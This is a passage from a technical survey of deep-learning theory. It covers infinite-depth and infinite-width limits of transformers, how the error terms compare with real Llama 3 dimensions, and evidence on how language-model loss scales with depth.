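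As the head size d_k grows, all heads become the same. In this limit, stable training by gradient descent requires dividing the inner product of query and key by d_k, as μP does, instead of the usual √d_k. Queries and keys start out independent, so their inner product is of order √d_k, and dividing by d_k leaves scores of order 1/√d_k. Every head therefore initially gives all tokens nearly equal weight. Training then changes the scores by averages over the d_k coordinates of a head, and for large d_k these averages become the same in every head.

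Bordelon and colleagues checked this on vision transformers trained for 2,500 steps on CIFAR-5M, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10. The variance of the attention scores across heads fell as 1/d_k². When they divided by √d_k instead, the variance did not fall at the sizes they tested.

If the number of heads grows at a fixed head size, each head follows its own random path through training, independently of the others, and only averages over heads become deterministic. The Transformer Mean ODE describes this case, since Z_att(s) has a distribution of values. Developers have mostly widened their models this way. For example, every size of Meta's Llama 3 has heads of size 128, and the larger models have more of them.

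The trade-off in the depth limit is sharper for attention than for perceptrons. With branches scaled by 1/√L, the covariances between streams have some structure before training, but the blocks are lazy, so the query and key weights barely move. If the head size is also large, the attention scores stay at zero throughout training, and attention can only average over tokens. With branches scaled by 1/L, attention blocks learn, but they contribute nothing to the covariances before training.

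The 1/L multiplier slowed the start of training in the vision transformers. A model with 64 layers learned more slowly at first than one with 4, although their final covariances were similar after one pass through the data. In a separate comparison of models with 4 to 32 layers, for the same compute, the deeper models reached a lower loss with 1/L than with 1/√L.

Bordelon and colleagues also trained small language models for 10,000 steps on web text, with a 1/L multiplier. The base model had 4 layers and 8 heads of size 8. Adding heads lowered the loss under every scaling of the attention scores they tried. Enlarging the heads helped much more when the scores were divided by √d_k, as one would expect if identical heads waste capacity. Adding layers, up to 64, brought little or no improvement. These models may have been close to their depth limit, but the narrow residual stream (D = 64) could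 also have hidden any benefit of depth.

### Attention before training and the Shaped Transformer

Untrained attention can make the vectors of all tokens point in the same direction, which researchers call rank collapse. To see why, suppose that every head weights all tokens equally. Each token then receives the same vector from the block, a random matrix times the average over tokens. Let q̄ be the mean squared coordinate of that average. If a block keeps a share 1 − γ² of the stream's squared length and adds a branch of weight γ, the expected covariance of tokens a and b becomes

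(1 − γ²) q(a,b) + γ² q̄

The variance q(a,a) follows the same rule. The difference q(a,a) − q(a,b), which measures how distinct two tokens of equal length are, is therefore multiplied by 1 − γ² in every block. With γ² = 1/8, about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of the difference remains after 150 blocks.

A 1/√L multiplier prevents this. The stream no longer shrinks, so the difference does not change, while q̄ grows by a factor of e over the whole network. If many tokens start with variance 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.2, their correlation at the output is about 0.40, however deep the network is.

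Noci, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Shaped Transformer*, keep γ constant and change the attention instead. For small scores, the leading term of softmax gives each of T tokens the weight 1/T, and no rescaling of the scores makes this term small. They therefore subtract it and add the identity matrix, so that each token attends mostly to itself. They also divide the scores by an additional factor proportional to √D. The matrix of attention weights becomes

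A = I + softmax(scores) − (1/T) × (matrix of ones)

Each block now changes the covariances by a drift of order 1/D and random fluctuations of order 1/√D. If depth and width grow in proportion, the covariances between tokens follow an SDE with time variable l/D, like the one Li, Nica and Roy derived for plain networks with shaped ReLU. Perceptron blocks add their own drift and noise to the equation. Unlike shaped ReLU, shaped attention also affects the noise.

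The drift is cubic in the covariances, so a solution may blow up. The theorem therefore describes the network only until the covariances exceed a chosen bound. Noci and colleagues had to start from unrealistically large token vectors to produce this instability in simulations. The SDE matched the distribution of correlations well in simulated networks with 150 layers of width 200. In preliminary training runs, shaped transformers without layer normalisation learned about as fast as well-tuned ordinary ones.

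The equation runs from 0 to L/D, which is 0.75 in that simulation. For Llama 3 405B, L/D is only 0.008, so with coefficients of order 1 the covariances would barely change. The proportional limit is more informative for networks about as deep as they are wide. *Homogenized Transformers* (2026) keeps a normalisation layer after each attention block and also derives a differential equation, which may be stochastic. Like the Shaped Transformer's SDE, this equation describes only untrained networks.

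### Real sizes in the error terms

For perceptron blocks, the proved error of the stream has terms of order 1/L, √(D/(LM)) and 1/√D. The table evaluates these terms for four models with every constant set to 1, so the percentages illustrate how the terms compare but do not estimate a model's actual error. Here L counts layers, each with one attention block and one perceptron block. The Llama dimensions come from Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The 12-layer model has the shape of the smallest GPT-2.

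| Model | Layers L | Embedding dimension D | Perceptron width M | 1/L | √(D/(LM)) | 1/√D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer model | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 8.3% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 3.1% | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 28,672 | 1.3% | 6.0% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 53,248 | 0.8% | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The sampling error of the perceptrons, √(D/(LM)), is the largest term in every row. It shrinks only threefold from the 12-layer model to the 405B model, while 1/L shrinks tenfold. If Chaintron and colleagues' conjecture about the output is right, the term there is D/(LM), which is 2.1% for the 12-layer model and 0.24% for the 405B model.

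The unknown constants can change this ranking. With the coefficients fitted to the output errors of small tanh networks (0.15/L, 0.15 D/(LM) and 0.9/√D), the three terms for the 405B shape would be 0.12%, 0.04% and 0.7%, so the finite embedding dimension would cause most of the error. For the 12-layer shape they would be 1.3%, 0.3% and 3.2%. But there is no reason to expect the same coefficients in a language model.

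For attention blocks, even the order of magnitude is uncertain. If M counts heads, then D = M d_k gives

D/(LM) = d_k/L

The ratio d_k/L is 128/126, or about 1, for the 405B model, and 64/12, or about 5, for the 12-layer model. An error term of order 1 is too large to treat as a correction. Widening the model at a fixed head size would not help, because d_k/L would stay the same. Chaintron and colleagues also found in experiments that networks approach a different limit if D/(LM) tends to a positive constant instead of zero.

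If each head instead counts as d_k units, D/(LM) is 1/L, or 0.008 for the 405B model. Chizat treats the head size as a constant, so his theory does not determine which count is more accurate.

The case of equal attention weights supports the smaller value. Each head then computes W_Oᵀ W_V times the average over tokens, which is equivalent to d_k linear neurons. An attention block with M heads is therefore a linear perceptron block with D neurons, and its sampling error is that of D independent units. But once heads attend to different tokens, the d_k units in a head share one set of attention weights, so a random error in those weights affects all of them. The effective number of units per head is probably between 1 and 128 and may well change during training.

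Llama 3 complicates the count further because groups of 16 heads share their keys and values. The 405B model has only 8 such groups per layer, and counting each group as one unit would make D/(LM) 16. This count is surely too pessimistic, since each head in a group still has its own queries and output weights.

### Assumptions that production transformers break

Layer normalisation is probably the least harmful of the differences between the theorems and practice. Chaintron and colleagues note that normalising the stream would help prevent explosions in the limiting equation. Gibson and Reisinger expect better bounds with normalisation, because it stops the exponential growth of the stream that their proof has to allow for. In a pre-normalised transformer, the normalisation is part of the block's function, which stays smooth unless the stream comes close to zero. The transfer experiments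 of Bordelon, Noci and colleagues also showed no sign of a problem.

Llama 3's lack of a branch multiplier is more serious. Meta describes the model as a standard transformer with a few small modifications, none of which is a branch multiplier, so adding blocks lengthens the path of its residual stream. The table's value of 0.8% for 1/L therefore gives the size of an error only in a model of the same shape with the right multiplier, not of any known error in Llama 3 405B itself. CompleteP saved compute without retuning, which suggests that the multiplier also matters in practice.

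The size of the dataset is a serious problem for Chaintron and colleagues' bound but hardly for Chizat's, and Gibson and Reisinger allow fresh examples at every step. The 1/√D term may be a greater concern, because it bounds the error for each example while training depends on the covariances between all tokens at once. Late in training, Llama 3 405B processed batches of 16 million tokens with D = 16,384, about a thousand tokens for every coordinate of the stream. The matrix of covariances between these tokens has rank at most 16,384, while its counterpart at infinite D has no such limit. Even if every entry were accurate to about 1%, the matrix as a whole could be wrong in many directions. How much this matters depends on how many of these directions the model uses.

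The largest gap is the length of training. The theorems hold for a fixed number of steps, whereas the learning-rate schedule of Llama 3 405B covers 1.2 million. Chizat's general bound depends on the number of steps only through the total training time kη, so a large number of steps need not be an obstacle in itself. But Llama's total training time is also large, because the learning rates in its schedule add up to about 49. In its smaller scaling experiments, Meta set the weight decay at each step to 0.1 times the learning rate. If the 405B run used the same rule, decay alone would have shrunk the initial random weights by a factor of e^(−4.9), to less than 1% of their original size. The final weights would then consist almost entirely of accumulated updates, while the proofs control a network's distance from its limit only over a bounded amount of training.

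Two papers suggest ways to remove the restriction on training time, but neither fits language models well. Gibson and Reisinger expect their bounds to extend to unlimited training if the backward signal fades as the network approaches a minimum of the loss. This happens when a network can fit every example. In text, the next word is partly unpredictable, so the signal for individual tokens does not fade. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) studies the limiting transformer itself, trained in continuous time. It proves that the loss converges to its global minimum if it starts out small enough and the tangent kernel of the attention meets a further condition. But a language model with Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens starts with a loss of about ln 128,000, or 11.8, because its first predictions are close to uniform.

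There is some direct evidence that longer training makes the limit less accurate. Bordelon and colleagues trained vision transformers with 2 layers, heads of size 4 and different numbers of heads, and compared each model's predictions with an average over the widest models. Early in training, the squared difference fell in proportion to 1/M as the number of heads, M, increased, which matches the theory. By 2,000 steps, it fell more slowly with M. The researchers cite a theoretical model in which this effect comes from the low rank of the covariances in finite networks, which would connect it to the problem of large datasets. Llama's training schedule is 600 times as long as the one in this experiment.

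## How trained language models use depth, and how loss falls with it

The convergence theorems do not cover the long training of production models, but one can measure directly how much each layer of a trained model changes the residual stream and how much lower the loss is in deeper models. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) did both in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. They found that the depth-dependent part of a language model's loss falls roughly as 1/L, and they think this happens because most layers do similar jobs and average out each other's errors. In this section, L is the number of layers, not blocks.

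### Three hypotheses about depth

Liu and colleagues compare three ways a network could use many layers. In compositional assembly, each layer builds more abstract features from earlier ones, for instance going from syntax to meaning to reasoning. A deeper model would then reproduce the early layers of a shallower one and add new stages after them, and simple inputs would need fewer layers.

Procedural assembly is the smooth ODE picture, in which a deeper model follows the same path in finer steps.

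In ensemble averaging, each of the L layers computes an estimate of the same overall change to the residual stream, with its own error, and adds 1/L of that estimate. The errors partly cancel in the sum.

The last two hypotheses both imply that each layer changes the stream by about 1/L, but they differ in how similar neighbouring changes are. On a smooth path, successive changes point in almost the same direction, whereas under averaging they share only the intended change. If each layer's error is three times as large as the intended change, the cosine between two successive changes under averaging is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees.

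### The residual stream in Pythia models

Liu and colleagues ran about 2 million tokens of web text through Pythia, a suite of open language models of different sizes, and recorded the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream. In Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turn it by almost a right angle. The layers in between turn it by much smaller, roughly equal angles for 99.6% of tokens. The other 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, hardly change in the middle of the network. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers shrinks roughly as 1/L.

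Few tokens finish early and deeper models take smaller steps throughout, which is strong evidence against the strict form of compositional assembly. But groups of layers could still have different functions. To look for such groups, Liu and colleagues gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", disrupted the words for the landmark, and restored one intermediate vector at a time. An earlier group of layers seemed to retrieve facts about the landmark and a later group to extract "Seattle". If deeper models have larger groups instead of more of them, averaging could still happen within each group. The evidence for these groups is weak because it comes from one prompt, which the smaller Pythia models could not complete even without the disruption.

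Liu and colleagues measured the angle between neighbouring updates to distinguish smooth flow from averaging. The angle was large, so neighbouring updates are only weakly correlated. The size of the turns also suggests weak correlation. They represent the typical token in Pythia-410m by a turn of 0.45 radians in each of the 22 middle layers, or 9.9 radians in total. If all the turns had the same direction, the stream would make more than one and a half full rotations. Qwen-2.5 models gave similar results. OPT, an older family, differed more. On average it had no large turn in the last layer, and its cluster of early-stopping tokens was less distinct.

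### What the later layers do

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on grade-school maths problems. Attention and perceptron outputs drop sharply, relative to the size of the residual stream, around the middle of the network. Skipping a layer in the second half has little effect on what later layers compute and almost none on the processing of later tokens, but it affects the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer does. The second half therefore seems to adjust next-token probabilities without producing intermediate results that other layers use.

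They also found no deeper processing of harder problems, either across the difficulty levels of a maths benchmark or as questions required more steps of reasoning. In another test, they trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 from that of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Layers matched best at equal relative depth, so a layer halfway through one model corresponded to a layer halfway through the other. Layer time l/L assumes this correspondence, which would be hard to explain if the deeper model had added new stages at the end.

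Training may explain some of this. When Csordás and colleagues trained smaller transformers from scratch on maths problems, later steps of a calculation did use later layers. The effect was clearer when the models were not also trained to predict the questions.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended these measurements to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They define effective depth as the point where a model stops composing features and starts refining its prediction. It stayed at a roughly constant fraction of total depth as models grew, and neither harder tasks nor training on long written-out reasoning increased it. But the fraction depends heavily on the method used to locate the transition. For the 32-billion-parameter base model on a sentence-completion task, it is 69% if the transition is the layer where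 updates start to reinforce the stream instead of erasing parts of it, and 97% if it is the layer where the top five predictions decoded from the stream begin to overlap with the final ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are somewhat unstable.

The residual design itself can also produce a low score. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) uses a score that is 1 if the streams at all L layers are the same and L if they are unrelated. Even if every layer's update is at right angles to all the others, the streams at layers 20 and 21 have 20 updates in common, and the score is only 2L/(L + 1), or 1.94 for 32 layers. A score below 2 therefore does not show that layers are idle.

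Fifteen of the sixteen models they tested scored even lower than this, mostly because the updates of different layers are correlated. This is compatible with the weak correlation that Liu and colleagues found, because Gahtan and colleagues' measure compares which passages a layer treats alike and ignores rotations, so two updates can point in different directions and still count as similar. It is also compatible with averaging, which requires only that the errors be independent, even if the updates are correlated.

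Tests that remove layers give different answers about which layers are redundant. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) removed one layer at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted web text. Apart from the first layer, removing later layers did more damage than removing earlier ones. This may differ from Csordás and colleagues' results because the two studies measured different things, since a layer that only sharpens the next-word probabilities matters a lot for predicting text but very little for later computation. According to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), Kim and colleagues similarly found that which layers of Llama and Qwen look redundant can depend substantially on the objective used to identify them.

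### How fast the loss should fall

The three hypotheses also imply different relationships between depth and loss. Under compositional assembly, the rate at which loss falls with depth depends on the structure of the data, and there is no general exponent. For the other two, Liu and colleagues derive the exponent by adding up errors in the residual stream.

Let δ be the difference between the final stream and one that would give the best possible predictions. The loss is lowest at δ = 0, where its slope is zero, so a small error raises the loss in proportion to δ².

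Under averaging, each layer's estimate has an error of order 1 and is weighted by 1/L. If the errors are independent, their weighted sum is of order √L × 1/L = 1/√L, and the excess loss falls as 1/L. If the errors are identical, nothing cancels and the loss does not fall with depth. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the mean square of the weighted sum is proportional to r + (1 − r)/L. The first term does not depend on depth, so fitting loss against depth cannot separate it from the loss that no model could remove.

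For a smooth flow with fully trained layers, only the discretisation error remains. As in the Euler example, each layer contributes an error of order 1/L². If these errors all have the same direction, they add up to order 1/L, which gives an excess loss of order 1/L². If they are independent, they add up to order L^(−3/2), which gives an excess loss of order 1/L³.

If a smooth flow is undertrained, so that each layer has learned its step with a relative error of order 1, each layer's contribution is off by order 1/L, which is much more than the discretisation error. If these errors are independent, the loss is of order 1/L, as it is with averaging.

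| What limits the network | Error per layer | Final error, errors aligned | Final error, errors independent | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, or undertrained smooth flow | 1/L | 1 | 1/√L | Constant to 1/L |
| Trained smooth flow | 1/L² | 1/L | L^(−3/2) | 1/L² to 1/L³ |
| Trained smooth flow, second-order blocks | 1/L³ | 1/L² | L^(−5/2) | 1/L⁴ to 1/L⁵ |

The blocks in the last row evaluate the flow at the midpoint of each step, which is more accurate than Euler's method if the flow is smooth.

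A trained smooth flow need not be near the slower end of its range, even though the errors of Euler's method are usually aligned, because training can remove the systematic part of the discretisation error. The network does not have to use the exact rate of change at each step. For dh/ds = h, Euler's method multiplies h by 1 + 1/L at each step, whereas a network that learns its own weights can multiply by e^(1/L) and reach e without any error.

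### Students that copy a deeper teacher

Liu and colleagues tested these exponents on small residual networks. A random "teacher" network with 128 perceptron blocks and a stream of 32 numbers turned each input into probabilities for 128 outcomes, and "student" networks with 6 to 48 blocks learned to reproduce them. In one set of experiments, all the teacher's blocks had the same weights, so its stream followed a smooth path. In the other, the blocks had independent weights and the path resembled a random walk.

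With independent teacher weights, the loss fell with an exponent close to 1 throughout. With identical weights, the exponent was about 3 when the teacher's probabilities were relatively flat and about 1 when they were very peaked.

Training time explains the difference. When the probabilities were flat, the exponent was near 1 early in training and rose to 3 as the students converged. Peaked probabilities give a weak training signal because many different streams produce almost the same output. Students trained on them were still improving when training ended. In a further check, second-order blocks raised the exponent to about 4 for the smooth teacher and left it at about 1 for the random one.

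The students of the random teacher also resembled Pythia internally. Their updates were even across layers, shrank as 1/L, and were nearly perpendicular to neighbouring updates. Neighbouring updates were more similar in the students of the smooth teacher, but the angles between them were still far from zero, which Liu and colleagues attributed to limited training or to symmetries of the network. A large angle between updates therefore does not rule out an underlying smooth flow, so the resemblance to Pythia is weaker evidence than it seems.

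These experiments also don't show whether the average is over blocks or over neurons. A student with twice as many blocks has twice as many neurons, so its loss might depend on the total number of neurons rather than on the number of blocks. Varying the hidden width at fixed depth would distinguish these possibilities.

### The depth exponent in language models

To measure the exponent in real language models, Liu and colleagues used data from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, which trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted

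loss = E + c_D/D^p + c_L/L^q + c_T/T^r

where T is the number of training tokens and E is the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of text. After dropping the 40 runs with the highest loss, most of them at an early stage of training, they had 203 left. The exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. On average, the formula was within 0.4% of the measured loss.

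A depth exponent of 3 is six standard errors from the main fit's value, so a fully trained smooth flow with independent errors is very unlikely. An exponent of 2 is less than three standard errors away, but the case against it is stronger if L is replaced with L − 2 to leave out the unusual first and last layers, which gives an exponent of 1.1 ± 0.2. Refitting randomly resampled data gave 1.01 ± 0.02, an uncertainty 15 times smaller than the main fit's, which is hard to explain. The larger uncertainty seems more realistic because width and depth grow together in the Chinchilla models, making their effects difficult to separate.

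Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that all current language models have the same exponents: 1 for width, 1 for depth and 1/3 for training time. Data and architecture would then change only the coefficients. With these exponents fixed, the formula also fits Pythia, but the width and depth terms were fitted to six models with three adjustable constants. It also fits a third family, Farseer, but every Farseer model has the same ratio of width to depth, so those runs cannot separate the effect of depth from that of width.

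Part of the difficulty is that depth accounts for little of the loss. If the exponents are right, the data, width and depth terms are in the ratio 3:2:1 in a model with the best shape and training length for its compute, so depth contributes a sixth of the reducible loss. Liu and Gore estimate that the best ratio of D to L for the Chinchilla models is about 64, and that a ratio of 20 or 180 would add only a few per cent to the reducible loss.

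Experiments that deliberately vary model shape are more informative. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small language models in 152 shapes, with between 0.3 and 50 million parameters. The best depth grew with the number of parameters P as P^0.46. To compare this with the formula, we minimise c_D/D^p + c_L/L^q with P fixed, where P is proportional to D²L. This gives a best depth proportional to P^(p/(p + 2q)), or P^(1/3) if both exponents are 1. With p = 1, the measured 0.46 would require a depth exponent q of about 0.59. This result does not support a universal depth exponent of 1, but the models are very small and the larger ones trained on more data, so it does not refute one.

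Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, found that extra layers can raise the loss. At width 512, their 24-layer model did slightly worse than their 16-layer model. They trained each model once and used the same learning rate at every depth, so the deeper model may have needed different settings. The Chinchilla and Pythia fits could have a milder version of this problem. If deep models are less well tuned than shallow ones, the fitted exponent reflects the effects of tuning as well as depth.

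### Distance from the limit and distance from the task

The theorems measure how far a network is from an infinitely deep network trained in the same way, whereas Liu and colleagues measure how far it is from perfect predictions. A loss that falls as 1/L appears to mean that the stream is off by 1/√L, which at 100 layers is 10% before constants, compared with 1% for an Euler error of order 1/L. But Liu and colleagues' step from loss to stream error assumes that an infinitely deep network would make none of the errors in question.

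The linear network with 1/√L branches shows how much depends on this assumption. After one gradient step, its output is below its infinite-depth limit by a fraction 3/(2L). Suppose that the limit equals the target y. The squared-error loss (f − y)²/2 is then 9y²/(8L²), so it falls as 1/L². Now suppose that the learning rate is half as large, and the limit reaches only y/2. The loss becomes

(y²/8)(1 + 3/(2L))² ≈ (y²/8)(1 + 3/L)

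and its depth-dependent part falls as 1/L, although the relative error of the output is the same as before. Away from the minimum, the loss has a slope, and an error of order 1/L is enough to change it by order 1/L.

Real language models are also some way from the minimum, because their width and training time are limited. We would therefore expect an ordinary first-order correction to the infinite-depth limit to give a loss of the form Q_∞ + c/L, with no averaging of independent errors. But c should then shrink as models get wider and train for longer, because the slope of the loss shrinks. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula with a constant c_L, and it describes the Chinchilla runs well. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether c_L depends on width and training time.

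Ensemble averaging also resembles the sampling error in the theory of two-layer blocks. When M is proportional to D, the leading terms of the proved bound on the stream's error are of order 1/√L and 1/√D. If the limit also solves the task, squaring these terms gives contributions to the loss of order 1/L and 1/D, with both exponents equal to 1, as in the Chinchilla fit.

Weakly correlated updates are also consistent with this account. A network can be close to the Mean ODE even if neighbouring updates are weakly correlated, because at initialisation the random part of each block's contribution is of order √(D/M)/L, about as large as the drift that training adds. Still, the agreement may be a coincidence. If Chaintron and colleagues' conjecture is right, most of the stream's random error does not reach the output.

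Li asks whether scaling laws are convergence rates. One could treat the networks in a scaling study as a sequence that approaches a limit, with the loss as the quantity that converges. Convergence rates need not have simple exponents. The distribution of a scaled sum of n independent numbers normally approaches a Gaussian at a rate of n^(−1/2), but more slowly if extreme values are common enough. Euler's method also converges more slowly if the rate of change f varies irregularly in time. If f can change by as much as |t − s|^a between times s and t, with a below 1, the error after n steps falls only as n^(−a).

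With a = 1/2, the error of the stream would be of order 1/√L, and the loss would again fall as 1/L if the limit solves the task, so one cannot infer the mechanism from the exponent alone. Li also points out that compute is proportional to the product of squared width, depth, batch size and the number of steps, so a theory of how loss depends on compute needs a limit in which all four grow, not only width and depth.

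### A case that can be solved

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, calculate how loss depends on depth and training time together for transformers that work out a linear rule from examples in the prompt. Each prompt contains inputs x with their answers w · x, where w is new in every prompt, and the network must predict the answer for a further input. The network consists of attention layers without softmax, with a 1/L multiplier.

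In the simplest version, each layer performs one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, with step size γ/L. (These steps happen inside the forward pass, while the network's weights stay fixed.) Let λ_i be the variance of the inputs along direction i, and ω_i the average squared component of w in that direction. For long prompts without noise, the loss is

loss = Σ_i λ_i ω_i (1 − γλ_i/L)^(2L)

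If the inputs have the same covariance in every prompt, extra layers don't help. Training can replace the number γ with a matrix that rescales every direction correctly, and a single layer then computes the exact answer. That matrix fails when the covariance changes, so Bordelon and colleagues also rotate the covariance at random from prompt to prompt. Because the network can't learn the right rescaling in advance, it learns only the number γ and needs repeated steps.

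Suppose that λ_i falls as i^(−ν) and that the directions beyond i account for a share i^(−νb) of the initial loss, for positive constants ν and b. The step size γ/L cannot exceed order 1, or the steps would overshoot in the direction with the largest variance. After L steps, the network has therefore solved the directions with λ_i well above 1/L and made little progress on the rest. The boundary is at i = L^(1/ν), so the remaining loss is proportional to L^(−b).

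The exponent b comes from the data. A value of 1 would give inverse depth scaling, but for a reason not among Liu and colleagues' three hypotheses. The layers here are iterations of an algorithm, and a deeper network does better because it runs the algorithm for longer. A limited width D adds a loss of order D^(−νb), so the best depth grows as D^ν, which is proportional to width only if ν = 1. Liu and Gore accept that exponents can depend on the data in models like this one, but argue that large language models are in a different regime because their loss function is strongly nonlinear and their predictions are sharply peaked.

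The same model shows why a depth scaling law can differ from a convergence rate. Training starts at γ = 0 and increases γ gradually. While γ is much smaller than L, the factor (1 − γλ_i/L)^(2L) is close to e^(−2γλ_i) for every direction, so depth hardly affects the loss. In this phase, γ grows with training time t as t^(1/(2 + b)), and the loss falls as t^(−b/(2 + b)). Depth limits the loss only once γ reaches order L, after a time of order L^(2 + b). For b = 1, a network with eight times as many layers has to train 512 times as long before depth limits its loss.

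At a fixed training time, the difference from the infinitely deep network is of order 1/L, whatever the value of b. Early in training it even has the opposite sign. Expanding the factor gives

(1 − γλ_i/L)^(2L) ≈ e^(−2γλ_i) (1 − (γλ_i)²/L)

so at the same γ the finite network has the lower loss, and at first its γ also grows slightly faster. A shallow network thus starts out a little better than a deep one and ends up worse. The 1/L correction to the limit at a fixed number of steps describes the early part of this history, and the L^(−b) law describes the end.

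## Predicting one given network from the limit

The limits described so far apply to almost every network that a known training procedure produces. Someone with one finished network, however, knows its weights exactly but may not know how it was trained. They want to predict what that particular network does, for example its average output over many inputs, without running it on all of them.

The two problems can have very different answers. Two random inputs are nearly at right angles, but in an untrained ReLU network with 1/√L branches and a random output vector, their outputs have a correlation of about 0.14 across networks in the infinite-depth limit. The network's average output over all inputs therefore accounts for about 14% of the mean squared output. This average is typically 0.38 times the size of a single output and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The limit gives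 the distribution of this average correctly, but the best prediction from the limit for any single network's average is zero. Estimating it by averaging the network's outputs for seven random inputs gives a smaller mean squared error.

The limit is more useful after training with 1/L branches, because large networks trained in the same way compute nearly the same function. But calculating this function requires the training data and, in effect, repeating the training on an infinitely large network. The theorems also hold only with high probability, so they do not cover a network selected for its unusual behavior.

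### A differential equation built from the weights

*Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, by Michael Sander, Pierre Ablin and Gabriel Peyré, starts from the weights of a given network whose residual branches are scaled by 1/L. Let f(h, s) be a function that equals the output of block l at layer time s = l/L and changes continuously in between. Between two neighbouring blocks, f can interpolate their outputs, or it can be the output of a single block with interpolated weights. Either way, the network is exactly Euler's method for dh/ds = f(h, s), and the question is how far its hidden states are from the exact solution.

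If A is the largest size of the acceleration d²h/ds², each Euler step causes an error of at most A/(2L²). Later blocks can magnify this error, each by a factor of at most 1 + λ/L, where λ is the largest rate at which f changes with h. Adding up the errors from all L steps gives the bound

gap ≤ A (e^λ − 1)/(2λL)

This looks like an error of order 1/L, but A may itself depend on L. By the chain rule,

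d²h/ds² = ∂f/∂s + f′f

where f′ is the derivative of f with respect to h. The term f′f does not grow with depth if the blocks and their slopes are bounded. The term ∂f/∂s measures how f changes from one block to the next. If we blend outputs, f moves from one block's output to the next block's within a layer time of 1/L, so ∂f/∂s is L times the difference between the two. Let Δ be the largest such difference for the same stream h, and B the largest size of f′f. Then

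gap ≤ ((e^λ − 1)/(2λ)) (Δ + B/L)

The bound is of order 1/L only if neighbouring blocks differ by order 1/L. If they differ by a fixed amount, the bound does not shrink as the depth L grows.

For example, suppose the stream is a single number and each block outputs θ², whatever the stream's value. In a case from the paper, the weight θ alternates between 1 and −1, so every block adds 1/L and the network adds 1 in total. The ODE interpolates linearly between these weights, so θ passes through zero between consecutive blocks and the ODE adds only the average of θ², which is 1/3. If the weight instead falls slowly, with θ = 1 − l/L for l = 0, ..., L − 1, the ODE again adds 1/3, but the network now adds 1/3 + 1/(2L) + 1/(6L²).

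| Blocks L | Gap, slowly falling weights | Gap, alternating weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0517 | 0.667 |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.667 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.667 |

The bound on the gap is 1/L in the slow case and 2 in the alternating case, both within a factor of about three of the actual gap.

The alternating blocks all compute the same function, so interpolating between their outputs instead of their weights would have given the right answer. The same problem can arise in real networks, because reordering the neurons inside a block changes its weight matrices but not its function. A network's distance from the ODE assigned to it therefore depends partly on how one interpolates between blocks. The bound can also be too loose. The differences between independent random blocks don't shrink as depth grows, but with a 1/L multiplier the blocks' random parts average out, as in Chizat's Mean ODE.

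With 1/√L branches, the situation is worse because the natural limit is an SDE, and the weights of a given network fix only L increments of the Brownian path that drives it. In a stream with more than one coordinate, many paths have the same L increments but lead to different outputs, so the network does not determine its own limit.

### When training keeps neighbouring blocks similar

Because neighbouring blocks receive similar updates, blocks that start out similar can stay similar. Sander and colleagues prove this for linear blocks trained by gradient flow. If neighbouring weight matrices initially differ by at most a constant times 1/L, they continue to do so, with a different constant, however long training lasts. If the initial weights also approach a smooth function of layer time at a rate of 1/L, so do the trained weights, and the network converges to the corresponding ODE.

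The conditions require small initial weights and a very low initial loss. If the input coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, the matrix that the untrained network computes must be within about 0.04 of the target matrix in Frobenius norm. The later theorem of Marion and colleagues covers nonlinear blocks and does not need a low initial loss, but its constant grows with training time.

Without such conditions, training can produce networks that no smooth ODE describes. Solutions of an ODE in one dimension never cross, but when Sander and colleagues trained a 300-layer network to compute −x²/2, the paths of different inputs crossed.

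They also tested image networks in which all blocks of a stage share the same weights. After training with a few blocks per stage, they ran the same weights with many more blocks and a correspondingly smaller multiplier. Accuracy stayed above 94.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 95.3% before, and above 72% on ImageNet, compared with 73.1%. In networks like these, a shallow version does predict a deep one. When they then let the blocks differ and continued training, accuracy on ImageNet rose to 75.1%, so sharing weights had lowered accuracy.

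### Neighbouring layers in language models

Trained transformers have some smoothness across layers. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (Jeong, Paeng and Suh, 2026) compares neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B by the direction in the stream that each weight matrix reads from or writes to most strongly. The cosine between these directions averaged 0.82 for the query matrices of the attention blocks and 0.89 for their output matrices, but only 0.13 for the value matrices. Random directions would give about 0.01. Four of five other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

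This similarity is far above chance but much too weak for the bound. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.82 are 0.6 apart, whereas 1/L for this model is about 0.03. Data from one model can't show whether the difference shrinks as 1/L in deeper ones. The strongest direction may also be much smoother than the rest of the matrix. In a 16-layer network that Jeong and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, the average cosine was 0.96 for the strongest direction but only 0.25 for all directions weighted by strength.

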